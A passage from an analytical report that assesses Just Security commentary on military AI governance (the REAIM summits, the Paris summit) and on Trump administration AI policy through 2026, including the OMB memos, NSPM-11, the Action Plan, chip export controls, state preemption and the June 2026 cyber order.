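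Rosen wanted commanders to use the time that AI saved for pauses and closer checks. Officers can follow both this and the earlier advice to strike within minutes of approval if they take their time before approving a target and then act before the information goes out of date. Rosen also noted that the treaty on autonomous weapons that the UN secretary-general wanted by 2026 would probably not cover Gospel, which was neither fully autonomous nor a weapon.

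### What REAIM could do

The REAIM summits dealt with military AI in general, so they covered systems like Gospel. At the first summit, 57 states supported a vague Call to Action, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The United States also presented its own Political Declaration on military AI there. The declaration was non-binding but more specific, and included commitments to legal reviews and to senior oversight of weapons that use AI.

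*Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, by Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, previewed the summit. They valued REAIM as a place where governments could discuss military AI with companies and researchers. They thought it could build support for rules, but that the UN General Assembly had the authority to adopt them. They warned that many countries still saw REAIM as a Western project, and noted that the organisers had not invited Russia. A group of 35 countries, including China, had already negotiated the summit's Blueprint for Action.

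China and about 30 other governments at the summit then declined to endorse it. Vestner and Cleobury explained in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* that China mainly objected to wording about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel has not endorsed any of the three summit documents.

| REAIM summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
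|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways for Action | 39 | No | No |

Rosen attended the Seoul meeting and was disappointed that so many governments had refused principles that were "quite banal". In the Just Security podcast *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), Rosen said that Chinese representatives had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and took this as a sign that countries could share a worry without agreeing on a text. Their concern is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own forces, since Israel is an ally of China's main rival.

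Rosen thought the debate had focused too much on individual weapons and too little on how AI might start or widen a war. For example, an AI system might predict an invasion several months ahead. A government could then attack first and claim self-defence, describing the prediction only as "intelligence".

Just Security's *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI*, by Rosen and Bridgeman, is only a short page of videos and links. The practical steps are in the podcast and in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Rosen's article about a panel in Seoul on which Bridgeman spoke. Governments should:

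- publish their policies on military AI, and declassify redacted versions of their procedures for using it in intelligence work and decisions to use force
- review the legality of AI systems regularly, and share good practice with allies
- collect and publish case studies of responsible use
- agree on how international law applies to particular uses
- train their own forces, and help countries with fewer resources
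- bring more countries into the Political Declaration, with Washington putting pressure on allies such as Israel

A government could take several of these steps without waiting for a treaty or a new law, but it could just as easily decline, especially if its procedures would look bad in public.

### Binding or voluntary rules

In the Carnegie Council article, Rosen argued that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct might protect people better in practice than law, citing drone warfare as evidence. A year earlier, Rosen had drawn almost the opposite lesson from drone warfare, arguing that American guidance on drone strikes was no substitute for legal protection because it was full of exemptions and the government could suspend it in secret. Soldiers may well pay more attention to rules of engagement than to treaties, but Rosen's earlier objection still holds.

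In the Just Security round-up on the NSM, Chengeta called for binding treaties, starting with a framework convention on military AI, with separate protocols for particular technologies such as autonomous weapons. He also objected that the Political Declaration asks states to "minimize unintended bias", because human rights law requires them to eliminate discrimination, whether or not it is intended. He saw voluntary norms as a useful step towards a treaty, not a replacement for one. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, was less patient and complained that the first REAIM summit had fallen "woefully short" of calling for new law.

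The countries that mattered most did not want a treaty. In September 2024 Vestner and Cleobury listed the United States, Russia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea among the military powers that opposed any new binding agreement on autonomous weapons. But voluntary commitments proved fragile too. By then the Political Declaration had 54 signatories, which had begun to hold meetings, but the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. Chengeta was right not to rely on such norms, although a treaty would have faced the problem Chesterman described, that the states with the most advanced military AI had the least reason to join.

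Before the 2026 summit, Vestner and Cleobury judged that the American retreat had made global norms harder to achieve, but that REAIM could still help countries share working practices. Zena Assaad wrote after the summit, in Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), that endorsements had dropped to 39, but she considered the new document's advice on testing and procurement more concrete than anything in the earlier ones.

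### Security replaces safety in Paris

In a Just Security podcast recorded on the way back from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Rosen drew three conclusions. The first was that Europe, and France in particular, was turning towards innovation and lighter regulation, and hoped to specialise in putting AI to use. Rosen doubted that this would give Europe much influence over Washington, because most of the investment and infrastructure was American. The United States and Britain refused to join the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which 60 other countries supported, including China and India.

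Second, almost everyone now favoured open-source models, which developers release for others to use and modify. DeepSeek's success had made them a matter of national competition. Rosen thought governments should support open models and do more to protect the most advanced closed ones from theft.

The third conclusion was that "AI security appears to be the new AI safety". Under Trump the word "safety" had become politically awkward, while both American parties could support "security". Rosen welcomed the attention to security but stressed that it was very different from safety. A model perfectly protected from hackers might still behave dangerously. Two days after the podcast, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

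Rosen contrasted the Paris summit with the British summit held "last year", but the British summit took place in November 2023, fifteen months before Paris. The comparison also left out the Seoul summit of May 2024.

Rosen found the treatment of the Global South the saddest part of the Paris summit. Colleagues in government and civil society, some formerly at the UN, felt that the summit had left poorer countries behind and that nobody wanted a truly inclusive global framework any more. These were impressions from conversations, and the next summit, in India in 2026, gives some reason to qualify them. Ninety countries endorsed its declaration, compared with about 60 in Paris, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. But signing a declaration doesn't give a country much say over how companies elsewhere build AI.

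Rosen was most hopeful about technical ways of verifying agreements. At a security forum held alongside the summit, researchers described mechanisms built into hardware that might let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI arms control deal without having to trust each other. Chesterman had seen a similar advantage in regulating computing hardware, which inspectors can physically examine. The hardware mechanisms could help only if both countries wanted a deal.

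## How did it read the Trump administration's changes in 2025, and was it right?

Just Security's writers correctly expected Trump to keep much of Biden's policy on how federal agencies use AI. Their clearest error was Rosen's forecast that controls on chip exports to China would tighten. Trump began to loosen them in July 2025.

### Rosen's forecast

Between December 2024 and July 2025, Just Security published a series of 13 pieces on technology policy under Trump, covering border surveillance and cybersecurity as well as AI. According to the summaries on its *Tech Policy under Trump 2.0 Series* page, Scott Singer thought Trump's transactional foreign policy might help produce AI agreements with China. Janet Egan and Cole Salvador warned that without targeted oversight the United States risked a "Chernobyl moment", a public backlash that could cripple AI development.

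Rosen opened the series in Just Security on 16 December 2024 with "The AI Presidency", which made five claims that later events can test:

- Change might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary", because agencies had built up rules and habits that would be hard to dismantle, and some of these dated from Trump's first term.
- Trump would expand Biden's controls on chip exports to China and close the gaps in them.
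- AI companies would have more freedom to regulate themselves, with fewer reporting requirements.
- The US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, might not survive.
- Without more engagement abroad, "America First" could become "America Alone".

Rosen hedged most of these with words such as "may" and "likely", so events can count against them but seldom refute them outright.

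### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "dominance" in AI. It also gave OMB, the White House budget office, 60 days to revise Biden's two memos on AI, and the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The new memos came out on 3 April, ten days late, and the plan on 23 July.

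Memo M-25-21 covers how civilian agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Rosen discussed both memos with Joshua Geltzer two weeks later on the Just Security podcast *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* (2025). Both saw a lot of continuity. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, test systems before using them and monitor the results afterwards. They also had to take more care with "high-impact" uses, which for civilian agencies include decisions about civil rights, housing, credit, employment or health, according to ML Strategies, a consultancy. For example, an agency that wanted AI to help decide who got housing assistance would first have to test the system and assess its likely effects.

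Geltzer thought the new memos emphasised speed more and equity and diversity less. Rosen welcomed a requirement for agencies to publish AI strategies that ordinary people could understand, but worried about instructions to buy AI that "works well" when many agencies had not defined what that meant. Brookings, like Geltzer, saw continuity with Biden's policy, and Geltzer, a former Biden official, had no obvious reason to flatter Trump's administration. Trump's Energy Department also continued a late Biden initiative to put data centres on federal land, identifying 16 possible sites, but dropped its emphasis on clean energy.

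Rosen made one mistake in the podcast, saying that Trump had rescinded an executive order from October 2024. The order was issued in October 2023, and the NSM in October 2024.

The OMB memos exempted national security systems, as Biden's had. The NSM still governed those systems in April 2025, and Geltzer sensibly put its future in the "wait and see" category. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the NSM "and associated guidance". Under it, agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly, use several suppliers, and ensure that no company can disable or alter a system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant temporary exceptions. The background was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had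 refused to drop contractual limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

Opinions differ on how much this changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the NSM outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change". He meant mainly the principle that commanders remain responsible for how their forces use AI, though he doubted that people would trust this White House to apply it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum had no equivalent of Biden's framework of prohibited and high-impact uses.

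EPIC's point matters more for the people these systems monitor or label. NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance and the censorship of free speech, but unlawful surveillance was already forbidden. It gave officials 90 days to write a detailed policy, which should match the civilian OMB memo "to the extent appropriate". Rosen had suggested in the podcast that national security agencies should follow much of the civilian guidance, so the new policy could turn out better than the rescission implied. But the administration rescinded the old framework before its replacement was ready. "Evolutionary" described the civilian rules well in 2025, and the national security rules for Trump's first 16 months.

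### The AI Action Plan

In *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, which Just Security published two days after the plan's release, Sam Winter-Levy thought the plan had more in common with Biden's policies than its rhetoric suggested. Both administrations wanted to help American AI companies grow, increase the government's use of AI, and speed up permits for the energy and computing facilities that advanced models need. The main difference was that Trump's plan generally put innovation ahead of guardrails. It also called for the government to buy models only from developers who kept them free of "ideological bias", and to keep AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws.

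Winter-Levy was most persuasive on the conflicts between the plan and the administration's other decisions. The plan said that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, but a week earlier the administration had approved the sale to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. The plan also promised stronger enforcement, and the next day the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had taken at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors into China in three months. Winter-Levy expected the administration to have trouble tightening controls while Trump wanted a visit to Beijing and access to China's rare earths. That prediction held up well. Almost a year later, Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, found Trump's approach less aggressive than Biden's and attributed this to fear of China's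 rare-earth controls.

The plan did not address immigration, although about half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Winter-Levy considered this a serious gap in a plan to outcompete China, but understood the politics, because skilled immigration divides Trump's supporters in the technology industry from much of his base.

The plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy doubted that the center would have the staff to do this. The administration had often cut recently hired employees, who tended to know more about technology, and Congress had not established the center in law.

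Rosen was right that the institute was in danger, but it survived under a different name, CAISI. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The agreements don't show that CAISI had enough people to test the models thoroughly.

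### Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

Trump's policy on chip exports changed direction several times. The dates below come from Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) and Egan's article, and those for the diffusion rule and the newest controls come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's outgoing administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sets worldwide limits on chip exports by country |
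| April 2025 | The Commerce Department bars sales of the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The department says it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The department agrees to license H20 sales |
| August 2025 | The government lifts the H20 restrictions in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200, a more powerful chip |
| November 2026 | The department restricts chips for data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies |

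Brookings says the department officially repealed the diffusion rule in May 2025. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says the department only stopped enforcing the rule then and formally removed most of it in November 2026. The firm's account is more precise about the legal steps and is probably correct.

Rosen's forecast looked accurate in April 2025 but inaccurate from July. The November 2026 controls do close a gap, as Rosen had expected, that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in countries such as Malaysia. But they came almost two years into Trump's term, after he had approved the sale of better chips than Biden had allowed.

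The administration argued that selling chips to China would keep the country "addicted" to American technology, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it. Chinese developers would build their systems around Nvidia's hardware and its programming software, CUDA, and find it expensive to switch. Their money would support American research instead of Chinese competitors. Winter-Levy accepted that the government had to weigh these benefits against the value of denying China millions of chips, but complained that the Action Plan gave little guidance on how to do so.

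Egan acknowledged in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* that Nvidia's CUDA software makes it harder to switch to other chips. But Egan compared a chip to a generator, because its owner can run anything on it and replace it later. Anthropic and Google had reduced their dependence on Nvidia without any government telling them to, and China's government wanted its companies to do the same. Egan preferred renting out computing power or selling access to models, because the American supplier would keep some control.

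Michael Schiffer was more sympathetic to sales. In *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, written after the H200 decision, Schiffer wanted the government to focus on the machines that make chips, which are too large to smuggle and are produced by only a few companies in allied countries. American companies could then sell more chips where this didn't compromise a fundamental advantage. Schiffer objected to treating advanced chips as something to trade for soybean purchases, and to changing the rules so often that customers turned to Huawei.

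By mid-May 2026, Nvidia still had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies because the Chinese authorities would not allow it, according to Brookings. The authorities wanted a domestic chip industry, and they had learned from the H20 episode that Washington could withdraw its permission. This supports Schiffer's complaint about unpredictability and Egan's view that China would avoid dependence, though China acted sooner than Egan's argument required. Because the sales never happened, it remains unclear whether large sales would have made Chinese developers dependent on American chips or simply sped up their work.

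### Open models, the AI race and allies

Two days after the November 2024 election, Keegan McBride and Dean Ball said in the title of a Just Security article that the United States "must win" the global open-source AI race. Ball later joined the White House and helped write the Action Plan, which called for more investment in open models. Two days before the plan came out, Just Security published "Rethinking the Global AI Race" by Kevin Frazier and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre.

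The case for competing over open models became stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek released one that roughly matched the best American systems. If others usually build on a country's open models, that country may gain influence over what they build. Winter-Levy cautioned that the executive branch had limited money and influence in this area.

It also isn't obvious that the AI race has a finish line. Brookings argued that China cares more about getting capable, cheap models into its factories and businesses than about having the best model, and that a lag of a few months may matter little. That may be true for customer service or accounting, but a lag matters more in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws a few months before a rival's does can give defenders time to fix them. A government can accept this and still support open models for ordinary uses, so the case for open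 models doesn't depend on treating all of AI as a race.

Rosen worried in "America Alone" that racing would leave the United States isolated. That was a fair warning about diplomacy, since the administration did pull back from shared rules, as its refusals at the Paris and REAIM summits showed. But the article described the market poorly, because the administration was also looking for foreign customers. Its Action Plan aimed to get allies to build on American technology, though Winter-Levy pointed out that tariffs on those allies could destroy the trust this required.

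### State laws and one national rule

In 2025 Congress rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In its Action Plan, the administration then tried to use federal funding to discourage state AI laws, and in December Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding them.

In May 2025, the law professor David Rubenstein opposed the moratorium in a Just Security article, arguing that AI governance needed federalism. In July he warned that if the Action Plan's approach survived in court, it would "erode vital and enduring checks on presidential authority". Congress controls federal spending and had just declined to block state AI laws. If a president could get much the same result by withholding money, Congress and the states would lose some of their power to resist.

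The administration argues that AI developers operate across the whole country and should not have to follow dozens of different rules. In a later framework, it called the development of frontier models "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The framework would leave states their powers over child protection, consumer fraud, zoning and their own use of AI, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*. Supporters include the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, which complained in *Trump's AI order* of a "hodge-podge" of state laws.

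The argument for national rules on frontier models is strong, because a company can't easily train a different model for each state. But the NYU center pointed out that the administration wanted to stop states from regulating frontier development without having the federal government regulate it instead. That would leave the whole country without rules for it. Even a good national rule would not answer Rubenstein's objection unless Congress passed it.

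### The June 2026 order as a later test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models as the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute after technology executives objected.

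On 2 June, Trump signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft, before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

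Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who works for the NYU center whose director had proposed drug-style approval, gave the order qualified praise in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). She argued that cybersecurity is the best place to start, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, while the risk that it will help someone build a biological weapon is much harder to measure. She saw the order's main fault as letting a reckless developer stay out. CEI took the opposite view in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. It praised the rejection of licensing and worried about the government's growing role in choosing trusted partners.

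Olaizola Rosenblat was right that a voluntary scheme is weak, but went too far in saying that the order "quietly solves" the problem of measuring cyber risk. The order only told agencies to create a test, and they would still have to decide how many flaws, and how serious, make a model dangerous.

The order fits Rosen's 2024 forecast of more self-regulation, and CSIS doubted that it would change much because the main developers already shared models with CAISI. In Just Security (2026), J. Benton Heath instead called it the latest page in "the same playbook", in which Trump regulates through alliances with business leaders and control over the movement of goods, money and information. Within days the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Rosen correctly predicted fewer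 formal rules for AI companies but did not predict that the government would intervene so forcefully without them.
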